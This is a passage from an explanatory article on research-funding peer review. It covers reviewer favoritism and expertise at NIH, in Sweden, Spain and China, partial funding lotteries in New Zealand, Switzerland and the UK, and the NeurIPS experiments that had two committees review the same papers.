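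This loss comes from replacing about 5% of the funded projects. NIH funded 24,404 of the applications, and the simulation keeps that number fixed, so about 1,250 projects lose their grants and as many others replace them. If this reduces total citations by 2% to 3%, the projects that lost their grants must have averaged more citations than their replacements, by about half the citations of an average grant.

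The figure is less reliable than it looks as a forecast of what would happen if NIH excluded these reviewers. The simulation removes the estimated effects of a tie but keeps the same reviewers on the panel. A real ban would bring in substitutes, probably from further outside the field, who would also vote on every other proposal. The simulation also lowers an application's chances in proportion to its later citations, so a few very successful projects could strongly affect the result. The published abstract is more cautious than the draft and states only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. It seems safe to conclude that reviewers' intellectual ties did no great harm at NIH.

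Ties between reviewers and applicants also mattered less than which committee reviewed the proposal. A proposal one standard deviation better was about 6.3% more likely to be funded at the median committee, and 13.3% more likely at a committee better than three-quarters of the others. In the worst quarter to a third of committees, better proposals were less likely to win, possibly because those committees gave priority to goals associated with fewer citations, such as supporting new investigators. If committees had ignored ties, the median would have fallen from 6.3% to 4.7%. NIH would probably gain more by finding out why some committees choose badly than by policing citation ties.

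At China's National Natural Science Foundation, grant winners with a connection to a panelist later received 15% fewer citations than winners without one, and their work before the award was also weaker. The advantage of a connection nearly disappeared when the panelist sat on a committee for a different field or type of grant, which suggests that the advantage came from the panelist's influence over the decision.

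Favoritism can also do harm that isn't measured by citations of funded projects. Li told the economics association that a "clubby" field may put off students from minorities or rural universities before they ever apply. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports a similar argument from Li, that scientists already in the field may put less work into their research and applications if they expect reviewers to be biased against them. The size of the effect may also have changed since Li's data ended in 2005. NIH's institutes then funded mostly in order of score, but NIH has since told them to stop relying on paylines, so a slightly better score probably matters less now.

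### Personal ties in Swedish medical research

Li's study leaves out the closest relationships because NIH's rules remove them. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied such relationships at the Swedish Medical Research Council, using records available under Sweden's freedom of information law. They analyzed 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships in the 1994 round, whose scientific competence reviewers had graded from 0 to 4.

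Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with equally strong publication records. Men had an advantage of nearly the same size over women. The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions* reported that Wennerås said this "male bonus" was worth 20 extra papers in good journals. By that estimate, a tie to a committee member was also worth about 20 papers. The article also reported that the council drastically revised its criteria after the study.

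Committee members could not score applicants they had ties to, so the extra points those applicants received came from the other members. They may have been doing a colleague a favor or expecting one in return.

Another, more innocent explanation is that applicants with ties to committee members may have been in better laboratories. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, note that the panels seem to have considered the applicant's host laboratory, though it wasn't an official criterion. Wennerås and Wold's measure of productivity can't capture laboratory quality, and they didn't follow the applicants' later work to see whether the higher scores were deserved.

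Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis on applications that the council's successor received in 2004, with better adjustments for differences between committees and fields. The gender gap had reversed over the decade, and women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men. But applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had a bonus of about 15%. Both studies identified ties from the conflicts of interest that committee members declared (Sandström, 2011). They would have missed any undeclared friendships, which would probably make the measured bonus too small. Sandström adds that such studies are rare because funders seldom release the data.

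### Evaluators assigned by lottery

In both the Swedish and US studies, an applicant's ties could reflect something about the applicant that the researchers couldn't measure. Choosing evaluators at random solves this problem, but the best examples come from academic promotions rather than grant review. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied a national system in Spain that chose committee members by lottery from the eligible professors. Two equally good candidates with equally large networks could therefore get different committees by chance.

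When the lottery put a candidate's PhD advisor, coauthor or colleague on the committee, the candidate's chance of promotion rose by about half. Weaker ties helped too. Zinovyeva and Bagues concluded that favoritism dominated when the tie was strong, while evaluators with weaker ties could bring useful information. Li's results fit this pattern, since a citation is a weak tie, although she studied a different kind of decision.

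The Spanish figure shouldn't be applied directly to grants. NIH and most other large funders don't let an advisor or recent coauthor vote, so they have removed the ties with the largest effect. A promotion lasts for decades and can give the evaluator a permanent ally, which makes favoritism more tempting than with a four-year grant. Inside knowledge of an applicant's laboratory may also be more valuable to a grant panel, which judges a project that hasn't happened yet, than to a promotion committee, which judges a whole career, much of it public. The Spanish study is still the best evidence that strong ties cause better outcomes for applicants, because the lottery rules out the explanation that connected candidates are simply better.

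Italy has a similar system, with five evaluators drawn at random from professors who volunteer. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) uses the Italian records to study how evaluators' expertise affects their decisions. The records include about 300,000 reports by individual evaluators, which could help settle the question left open in Sweden. If a candidate's coauthor is randomly drawn for the committee and the other four evaluators also write more favorable reports, they are probably deferring to their colleague.

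### Why specialists can be both harsh and partial

Li found that reviewers favor work they have cited, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) also examined how reviewers' expertise relates to their scores. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that the harshest critiques in that study often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

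But these studies measure different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject of a proposal with the subjects of a reviewer's papers, while Li recorded whether the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Two scientists can spend their careers on the same disease without citing each other, perhaps because each thinks the other's methods are poor. Li counted such a reviewer as untied. A citation usually means the reviewer found the work useful, so Li's tied reviewers were a friendlier group than specialists in general.

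The settings also differed. The medical school hid applicants' names and had reviewers score alone, so reviewers couldn't knowingly help a particular person or argue for a proposal in front of colleagues. NIH reviewers could do both. An NIH grant also brings far more money to the reviewer's own line of research than the school's $2,500 prizes did.

Expertise could make a reviewer stricter, while a tie to an applicant could make the same reviewer more lenient. A liver specialist may find the same statistical flaw in two proposals on liver disease, one of them from an applicant whose methods the specialist has used for years and the other from a stranger. The specialist may consider the flaw fixable in the first proposal but fatal in the second. A reviewer from another field might miss the flaw in both and give both a higher score. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson found that the link between expertise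 and scores depended on how senior the reviewer and the applicant were, which is some sign of a personal element. They suggest that social networks may have a subtle influence.

### Recusal, outside reviewers and hidden names

Funders usually recuse reviewers from judging applicants they have ties to. This removes the reviewer's knowledge as well as their vote. It may not remove all the favoritism, since the Swedish bonus came from the remaining reviewers, who can favor a colleague's protégé without knowing anything more about the proposal. Moving the application to a committee where the tied reviewer doesn't serve would address this better, if another committee has the right expertise. The Chinese results also suggest this, since connections mattered little across committees.

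Recusal still makes sense for strong ties, because the Spanish evidence suggests that when an advisor or coauthor votes, favoritism outweighs the benefit of their knowledge about the applicant. Li's study doesn't contradict this, since NIH had already excluded reviewers with such ties. But it is evidence against extending the rule to every reviewer who has cited the applicant. The average applicant in Li's data had been cited by two of the 30 or so reviewers at the meeting, and those two were probably among the best qualified to judge the proposal.

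A funder can avoid personal ties without losing much expertise by choosing outside reviewers from the same field in another country, as many of the SNSF's are. These reviewers may still favor their own line of research. Reviewers from another field would be less likely to do that, but they would also know less about the subject, and based on Li's figures, that could do more harm than the reduced bias did good. Funders should therefore look for reviewers who know the subject well but aren't personally close to the applicant, though they are harder to find in smaller fields.

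Hiding names lets reviewers use their knowledge of the subject without knowing who the applicant is. NIH tested this on 1,200 real applications: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched to them, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Nakamura and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes*. Reviewers scored the applications by mail in two versions, one without identifying details.

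White applicants scored better than Black applicants when names were included. In the matched group, hiding the names halved the gap, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores didn't change. One explanation is that white applicants' reputations or universities had made the same proposals look better. Another is that redaction hurt their proposals more. Applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were, so removing those details can leave gaps, and white applicants may have relied more on them. Reviewers could also still sometimes guess who the applicants were.

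The experiment was about race and didn't measure ties. It shows that an applicant's identity can affect scores, but it didn't track which projects succeeded, so it doesn't show whether reviewers forecast better without knowing who applied. In another experiment, researchers put invented names suggesting different races and sexes on NIH proposals and found no clear effect on reviewers' initial scores. An invented applicant has no reputation and no friends on the panel, so the two results fit the idea that reviewers respond to what they know about a real person.

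Some of what reviewers know about applicants is useful. In NHLBI's cardiovascular grants, applicants' track records predicted citations better than panel scores did, and a panel that can't see names can't use those records. NASA partly addresses this problem by having panels assess anonymous proposals first and look at the team's qualifications only afterwards. Reputation then can't influence the first assessment, but the panel can still identify a team that is unable to do the work.

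A funder could also ask reviewers with ties to an applicant for written advice and leave the scoring to others. The advice might still be biased, and Li told the economics association that it's hard to get experts' information without their conflicts of interest. But specific claims are easier to check than a score. If a reviewer who knows the applicant's laboratory writes that its key result has been replicated twice, the panel can look up the replications.

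## Partial lotteries in New Zealand and Switzerland

A partial lottery leaves part of the choice of which applications to fund to chance. In New Zealand's scheme for unconventional health research, the panel decides only which applications are good enough to enter a draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding cutoff.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

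The Health Research Council, New Zealand's main government funder of health research, has awarded Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Each grant pays up to NZ$150,000 over two years for an early-stage idea that could change a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme worked up to 2019, when it made up about 2% of the council's spending.

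Applicants submitted six pages without their names. Three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was viable and whether it was potentially transformative, meaning that it could radically change what is known rather than just take the next step in current research. New Zealand is small enough that members might still recognize an applicant, and those who thought they did stepped aside for a replacement. Any application with at least two yes votes entered the draw. The council used Excel to give each one a random number, then funded them in ascending order until the money ran out.

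The Health Research Council of New Zealand kept the draw for 2026. Under its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), applications need a majority vote that they meet all three criteria, and panel members now vote online without meeting. According to the council's *2026 Explorer Grants* page, the third criterion is advancing Māori health, and the council still puts eligible applications in random order and funds down the list. Seven of the 2026 grants went to one university, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*.

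Under the guidelines, the council also makes the final decision, taking into account government priorities and the balance of its portfolio. If the council declined to fund an application that had won the draw, the funded applications would no longer be a purely random sample of those that passed.

Liu and colleagues give the numbers for the first seven rounds.

| Year | Applications | Rejected by the panel | Passed but not funded | Funded |
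| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panel did far more of the selecting than the lottery. It rejected 78% of applications, and 65% of those that passed got a grant. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every application that passed, so the lottery had no effect. A bold idea that two of the three panel members dislike never enters the lottery, so whether the scheme funds more unconventional work depends mostly on the panel.

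### What applicants thought of the lottery

The council surveyed all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 of them (39%) replied. Liu and colleagues report that 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't, with the rest unsure. For other kinds of grant, 40% favored using lotteries and 37% were against. Ten respondents suggested funding the outstanding applications directly and drawing lots only among the rest.

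Winners were more likely to reply to the survey, which probably made the lottery look more popular than it was. Among applicants who already knew their results, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panel had rejected. Of those who replied, 78% of winners and 44% of rejected applicants found the lottery acceptable. If non-respondents felt the same way as respondents with the same result, about 50% of all applicants who knew their results found it acceptable, compared with 55% of those who replied.

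The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and 37 of 50 (74%) approved of the lottery. Rejected applicants liked the lottery least, although the panel's vote had eliminated them and they never entered the draw. Their answers may reflect being rejected more than their view of lotteries.

In the survey, 75% of respondents said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, and only 16% said they spent less. The median application took about 10 days. Supporters of lotteries had hoped that applicants would spend less time if chance decided the result. Liu and colleagues think the likely reason most did not is that they still had to convince the panel before entering the draw.

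### Whether winning the draw raised output

In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett and colleagues used the New Zealand lottery as an experiment. They followed 88 researchers who had passed the panel, both winners and losers of the draw, for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, a health economics center at Oxford whose researchers worked on the study, calls it the first randomized experiment on how medical research funding affects academic productivity.

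Winners published papers at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval of 0.67 to 1.39. For citations, the ratio was 1.06, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43. The results are therefore compatible with the grant having any effect from cutting publications by a third to raising them by 39%, and Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls them inconclusive.

Settling the question would take a much larger experiment. In the study of NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000, a research grant raised publications by about 7%. If an Explorer Grant had the same effect, a trial as noisy as this one would need about 5,000 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a 20% effect would require about 700. The council funded only 56 applications in seven years, so collecting that much evidence from this scheme alone would take decades.

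Less than four years is also a short time to judge research that the council chose because it might change a field.

### The Swiss trial with fellowships

The SNSF first tried drawing lots between 2018 and 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, a program that lets researchers with recent PhDs spend up to two years abroad. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) examines 134 applications from the program's August 2019 call.

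Two panel members scored each application. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) funded the 37 highest-scoring applications and rejected the 30 lowest-scoring, and the panels met to discuss the other 67. The panels couldn't decide between eight of these, so the SNSF drew lots and funded four.

Bieri and colleagues then simulated a cheaper process without meetings. They ranked applications by average review score and drew lots whenever the funding line fell within a group with identical averages. With only the two panel members' scores, 23 applications would have gone into draws. With a third reviewer from outside the panel, 19 would have. Coarse scores and few reviewers produce many ties, and a meeting breaks some of them.

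The version with three reviewers matched the real decisions on 80.6% of applications. Bieri and colleagues call this "remarkable", since separate panels reviewing the same proposals have often agreed no more than that. But the two processes shared two of their three reviewers, and much of the agreement came from the easy cases at the top and bottom. Agreement was 64% among the 67 applications that the panels discussed, compared with about 50% if the same number of winners had been chosen at random.

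Skipping the 31 hours of meetings for the two calls in 2019 would have saved about US$91,000, or 55% of the evaluation costs. If the discussions improved the choices, that money was probably well spent. Bieri and colleagues didn't follow the fellows' careers, so their results can't show whether using panels or averages led to better choices.

### Tie-breaks in all Swiss schemes

In 2021 the SNSF allowed its evaluators to draw lots in every funding scheme. The SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes a draw that anyone could check, in which staff seal slips of paper with the proposals' numbers in opaque capsules and someone draws the capsules from a clear bowl on camera. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible. The SNSF also tells applicants when a draw decided their result, so unsuccessful applicants learn that the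 panel thought highly of their proposal.

The first draw in project funding, its main scheme, took place in March 2021 and involved nine of 278 proposals.

To decide which proposals are too close to separate, the SNSF uses the ranking model that Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) set out in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. The model treats each score as a sum of four parts:

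score = average of all scores + quality of the proposal + strictness of the reviewer + random error

The proposals' true quality is unknown, so a computer generates thousands of rankings that are plausible given the scores. A proposal's expected rank is its average position across these rankings. This equals one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better.

Here is an invented example with six proposals, money for four, and only eight simulated rankings.

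| Proposal | Rank in each simulation | Expected rank | Middle half of ranks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Funded |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 2 | Funded |
| C | 3, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 3, 2 | 3.6 | 3 to 4 | Draw |
| D | 4, 5, 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | Draw |
| E | 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 3, 6, 5 | 4.4 | 4 to 5 | Draw |
| F | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5.9 | 6 | Rejected |

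The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the funder can afford, which here is D, at 4.0. Removing a proposal's two best and two worst ranks leaves the middle half. The middle ranks of A and B are all above the line, so both get grants without a draw. F's are all below it, so F gets no grant. The middle ranks of C, D and E all reach the line, so those three enter a draw for the two remaining grants. A funder that used only the expected ranks would have chosen C and D.

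Most statisticians would use an interval that covers 95% of the plausible ranks. Heyard and colleagues used 50%, which they call a "political choice" to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. The number of proposals in a draw therefore depends on both the evidence and how much randomness the funder will tolerate.

Heyard and colleagues tried the model on fellowship applications from February 2020. Under the model, three of the five panels would have needed no draw, and each of the other two would have drawn two winners from four applications. The researchers also simulated panels of ten reviewers scoring 50 proposals with known true ranks. The root mean squared error in rank was about 2.1 places with simple averages and about 1.9 with the model. This is a small improvement, and real reviewers probably make messier errors than simulated ones.

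It's also unclear whether the model could replace panel meetings. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* (Heyard, Pina and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to 1,006 proposals for European research training networks, using only the scores that experts gave before they met. Those scores predicted the experts' final decisions so poorly that the paper recommends using them only to weed out the weakest proposals. But nobody knows whether the changes made at the meetings improved the decisions.

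### How often the SNSF draws lots

After using the model for two years, the SNSF hired consultants to review its procedures. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) reports that 6% of submitted proposals entered a draw on average, ranging from none in one scheme to 12% in another. Individual panels differed more. One fellowship panel in the humanities and social sciences sent 29% of the proposals it discussed to a draw, while a project funding panel in the same fields sent 1%.

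CultureBase also compared the model's decisions with a ranking by simple averages. The ranking would have led to the same decision for 99.8% of the proposals that the SNSF funded without a draw and 99.6% of those it rejected without a draw. The model's main practical effect is therefore to decide which proposals enter the draw. In this comparison, 8.2% of proposals entered it. With simple averages, 3.3% of all proposals would have moved from the draw to certain funding, 3.7% would have moved to certain rejection, and 1.2% would still have needed a draw because they were tied.

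Many panel members thought the SNSF drew lots too often. In interviews, several said that about 5–10% of funded grants should be chosen by lot, but they believed the share was as high as 25–33%. CultureBase called the concern largely unfounded, because the average was 6%, which is within the range they wanted.

However, the 6% is a share of submitted proposals, while the panel members were talking about a share of funded grants. CultureBase's comparison implies that draws decided roughly 8–10% of SNSF-funded grants, which is still within the target but at the top of it. A member of the panel that sent 29% of its discussed proposals to a draw could have been right about that panel.

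CultureBase judged the procedure effective because more proposals entered draws when their scores were close together or when reviewers disagreed. This shows that the model works as its designers intended, but the evaluation did not measure whether the SNSF now funds better research.

Only 62% of panel members said they understood the ranking model at least reasonably well, the lowest figure for any stage of the process. Most applicants, reviewers and panel members still supported drawing lots at the funding line if it was done well. One panel member said that without a lottery, "you are really going to invent arguments to reject".

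### Using a draw to test a panel

The winners and losers of a draw have all passed the same panel, so comparing them measures only the effect of the money.

To test the panel, a funder has to record reviewers' scores before the draw, hide them from whoever later judges the results, and follow everyone who entered. If the scores predict results, people with better scores should do better than others in their group, both among winners and among losers. Because chance decides who gets the money, a better score can't improve someone's odds of funding, and staff can't fund proposals out of order, as NIH staff did. Staff would also have to give every winner the same terms.

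The invented figures below show average papers per researcher in such an experiment.

| Panel score | Won the draw | Lost the draw | Effect of the grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Low | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The panel forecast well here, since high scorers published more whether or not they won a grant. But a grant made more difference to the low scorers, perhaps because the high scorers could find money elsewhere. A funder that wants the most extra research should therefore fund the low scorers. Someone who studied only funded grants would compare the high scorers' 12 papers with the low scorers' 8 and conclude that the funder should back high scorers.

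Neither New Zealand nor Switzerland currently runs this experiment. The New Zealand council doesn't score or rank applications, so it could at most compare those that all three panel members supported with those that only two did. The SNSF has detailed scores, but only proposals with nearly the same rank enter its draws. This range restriction would be so severe that even an excellent panel would seem unable to predict anything.

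A funder that wanted to test its panel would need to draw from a much wider range of proposals, such as the top half. It would also need to follow about 200 funded projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 between scores and results, the rough estimate for NIH's full range of applications. If the true correlation were 0.075, it would need to follow about 1,400.

Such a draw would still leave out the proposals that the panel liked least. The funder could include them by giving every proposal some chance, such as 50% for the top third, 10% for the middle third and 2% for the bottom third. Each funded project from the bottom third would count 50 times in the analysis, because it represents 50 similar proposals. This would come close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted, but a few grants would go to proposals that the panel thinks are poor. The results for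 the bottom third would be very uncertain, because only a handful of its projects would be funded.

### Costs and the mix of applicants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The academy wanted to reduce the work for applicants and assessors, but applicants as a group are spending more time than before unless each application now takes about 45% less time to write.

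Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the increase came from a change in who applied. They were still slightly underrepresented among the winners. The draw is random, so if that gap is more than chance or rounding, it must come from the first stage, where the fellows judge quality.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things may have changed in the same years. A lottery could attract people who expect a panel to overlook them, but publicity about the lottery could also attract applicants. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see how the research turns out. Barnett and Clarke are analyzing the results, and with this many applicants they should be able to measure the effect of a grant much more precisely than they could in New Zealand.

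A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, held its lottery before peer review. Applicants sent only an outline of up to 1,500 characters, and the foundation randomly selected 500 of them to submit full proposals for review. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimated that this cost less than the foundation's earlier process. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*.

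Drawing lots first saves much more time than drawing them last, because most of the work in a competition is writing proposals. If 1,000 people apply and 500 win the draw, the other 500 lose only the hour or two they spent on an outline. But about half of the best ideas also drop out before any expert has read them. That seems reasonable if many of the ideas are about equally good, but not if a few are much better than the rest.

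The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private funder, also reports that more women won funding after it introduced a partial lottery. Women submitted one in six of the proposals it approved before 2017 and one in four of those it approved afterwards, in line with their share of participants.

### Arguments for and against

Some Swiss panel members feel that drawing lots means giving up their responsibility to choose. The usual reply is that chance already strongly influences decisions near the funding line, and a draw makes this explicit. It also saves the panel from arguing over differences too small to judge, where personal preferences may decide. This is a good argument for breaking ties by lot, but a much weaker one for giving every proposal that passes the same chance.

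*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) points out that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund a clearly weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. Suppose the threshold is 5 on a scale where higher is better, and three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 8 and another 5, 5 and 6. Every reviewer prefers the first, but both proposals have the same chance in the draw. The paper lists the New Zealand council and the British Academy among the funders that use this rule.

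The New Zealand council doesn't know which applications are clearly stronger because it chose to ask its panel only for yes or no votes. Some applicants wanted outstanding proposals funded directly. This is a sensible solution, since it would prevent the worst cases, in which an outstanding proposal loses the draw to a weaker one, and keep the draw for the rest.

Scores don't need to be very accurate to be worth using. Suppose a funder can pay for a third of the proposals that pass, and scores correlate with later citations at only 0.075, the rough figure for funded NIH grants. Funding the best-scored third would yield about 47 more citations per grant than funding a random third, a gain equal to 16% of the NIH average. Reviewing proposals costs only about 1% of the value of the grants, by the Australian estimates, so a funder that replaced its reviewers with a lottery to save money would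 probably lose more than it gained.

This calculation is based on citations, and a funder might reasonably accept fewer of them in exchange for more unusual research. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether reviewers are wrong to mark down unusual proposals, and the evidence on novelty doesn't settle that. Li and Agha also found that NIH's scores were most informative about the most highly cited papers, which a lottery is supposed to help find.

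Goldberg and colleagues object to the Swiss procedure for a different reason. They prove that if the funder's statistical model is right, some fixed choice of winners is always at least as good as a draw. In the example with six proposals, C and D each belong in the top four in six of the eight simulated rankings, and E in only four. If the funder gave its last two grants to C and D, an average of 1.5 of those grants would go to proposals in the true top four, compared with 1.33 if it drew two of the three at random. The loss from drawing is small because the proposals are close, but there is no reason to accept it under the model.

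Under the Swiss rule, a larger budget can also reduce a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose two proposals are in a lottery for one grant, so each has a 50% chance. The funder then finds money for one more grant, which moves the funding line down to a cluster of four more proposals. Now six proposals compete for two grants, and the original two have a 33% chance each.

A draw makes more sense for a funder that doesn't trust its statistical model. Reviewers may share a bias that no formula can detect, and the funder may not know how likely that is. Goldberg and colleagues propose a method called MERIT for this case. The funder gives each proposal a range of plausible quality, and MERIT sets each proposal's odds of funding to get the best expected result under the least favorable ranking that fits those ranges. It never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range lies above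 the first one's. In tests on synthetic data based on Swiss grant reviews and conference papers, MERIT did about as well as existing methods when the statistical model was right, and better in the worst case.

Fairness is another reason to draw lots. If a panel can't tell which of two proposals is better, a draw gives both applicants the same chance, while a discussion may favor the one whose work a senior panel member knows. But a draw prevents the panel from correcting an imbalance. In the 2019 fellowship call, women did somewhat better after panel discussions than they would have on reviewers' scores alone. Bieri and colleagues suspect that the panels took the SNSF's aim of promoting women into account.

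A lottery can also limit the damage from an error that reviewers share. If every reviewer wrongly gives a promising method a mediocre score, a panel that funds only the top proposals will reject it every year. A draw wide enough to include mediocre scores will sometimes fund it, and the results may then show that the reviewers were wrong. The Swiss draws are too narrow to do this, while New Zealand's could do it only for an idea that at least two of the three panel members already consider transformative and viable.

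## Machine learning reviews and tests of other selection rules

Grant funders seldom review a proposal twice or find out what became of the ideas they rejected. Machine learning conferences offer evidence on whether separate reviews agree and on what happens to rejected work. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at these conferences, where volunteers score each submission. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepts about a quarter of submissions and has twice had separate committees judge the same papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the scores of papers it rejects. Many of these papers later appear elsewhere, so researchers can count their citations.

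However, a finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal because it includes the results. If reviewers struggle even with finished papers, they are unlikely to do better with proposals.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, with at least three reviewers per paper on each committee. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers, so a second review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

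*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat, in 2021, of the 2014 experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if each had accepted the same share at random. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their first reviews, and the 23% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%, almost the same as in 2014.

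The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. With three or four reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of roughly 0.3 for a single reviewer, which is within the range for grant reviewers. Seeing results doesn't seem to have made paper reviewers agree much more than grant reviewers do.

Discussion didn't do much to increase agreement between the committees either. In 2021, the correlation between them was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. The mock NIH panels gave a similar result. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous decision can depend on who is on the panel.

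Senior reviewers later saw the other committee's reviews and commented on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they supported their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated how the results would change if the conference accepted fewer or more papers.

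| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Same figure if chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those picked for talks or special attention | 3% | 89% | 97% |
| Accepted papers, minus the most doubtful | 16% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual decisions | 23% | 51% | 77% |
| Accepted papers, plus near misses | 34% | 43% | 66% |

A funder at NIH's 13% is in the difficult part of this table. The top row probably exaggerates the problem, because the organizers also considered how many people would want to hear a talk. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had scored better, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy, which could have pushed the two decisions apart.

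A simulation suggests that ICLR is similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The method underestimated disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment (21.9% instead of 26.6%), so the real rate at ICLR may be higher. Submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no clear trend in disagreement, so the growth of the field is probably not the main cause.

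### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation between log citations and review scores was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

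Range restriction accounts for part of the difference. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted the top quarter, the scores of accepted papers would vary only about two-thirds as much as those of rejected ones. That alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The gap between 0.15 and 0.05 could be chance, since the standard error of the lower figure is 0.05. Cortes and Lawrence also found only a little over half of the rejected papers.

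This pattern is the opposite of what Li and Agha found at NIH, where scores were most informative among the best grants. One conference is weak evidence compared with their 137,215 grants, but it includes rejected work, which the NIH study couldn't. Judged by citations, some of the rejections were serious mistakes. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

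Asking reviewers about impact might help a little. Their answers on whether each paper could have a major impact correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations. A funder that used confidence to choose proposals might therefore mostly reward good writers.

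Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Since reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better if they make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected. At least 427 of the rejected papers later appeared at another conference or in a journal.

### Golden tickets

Averaging scores can hide one reviewer's strong support. On a scale where higher is better, a proposal with scores of 9, 4 and 4 averages 5.7 and ranks below one with three 6s. The reviewer who gave the 9 may have seen something the others missed. A golden ticket lets that reviewer secure funding for the proposal despite its lower average.

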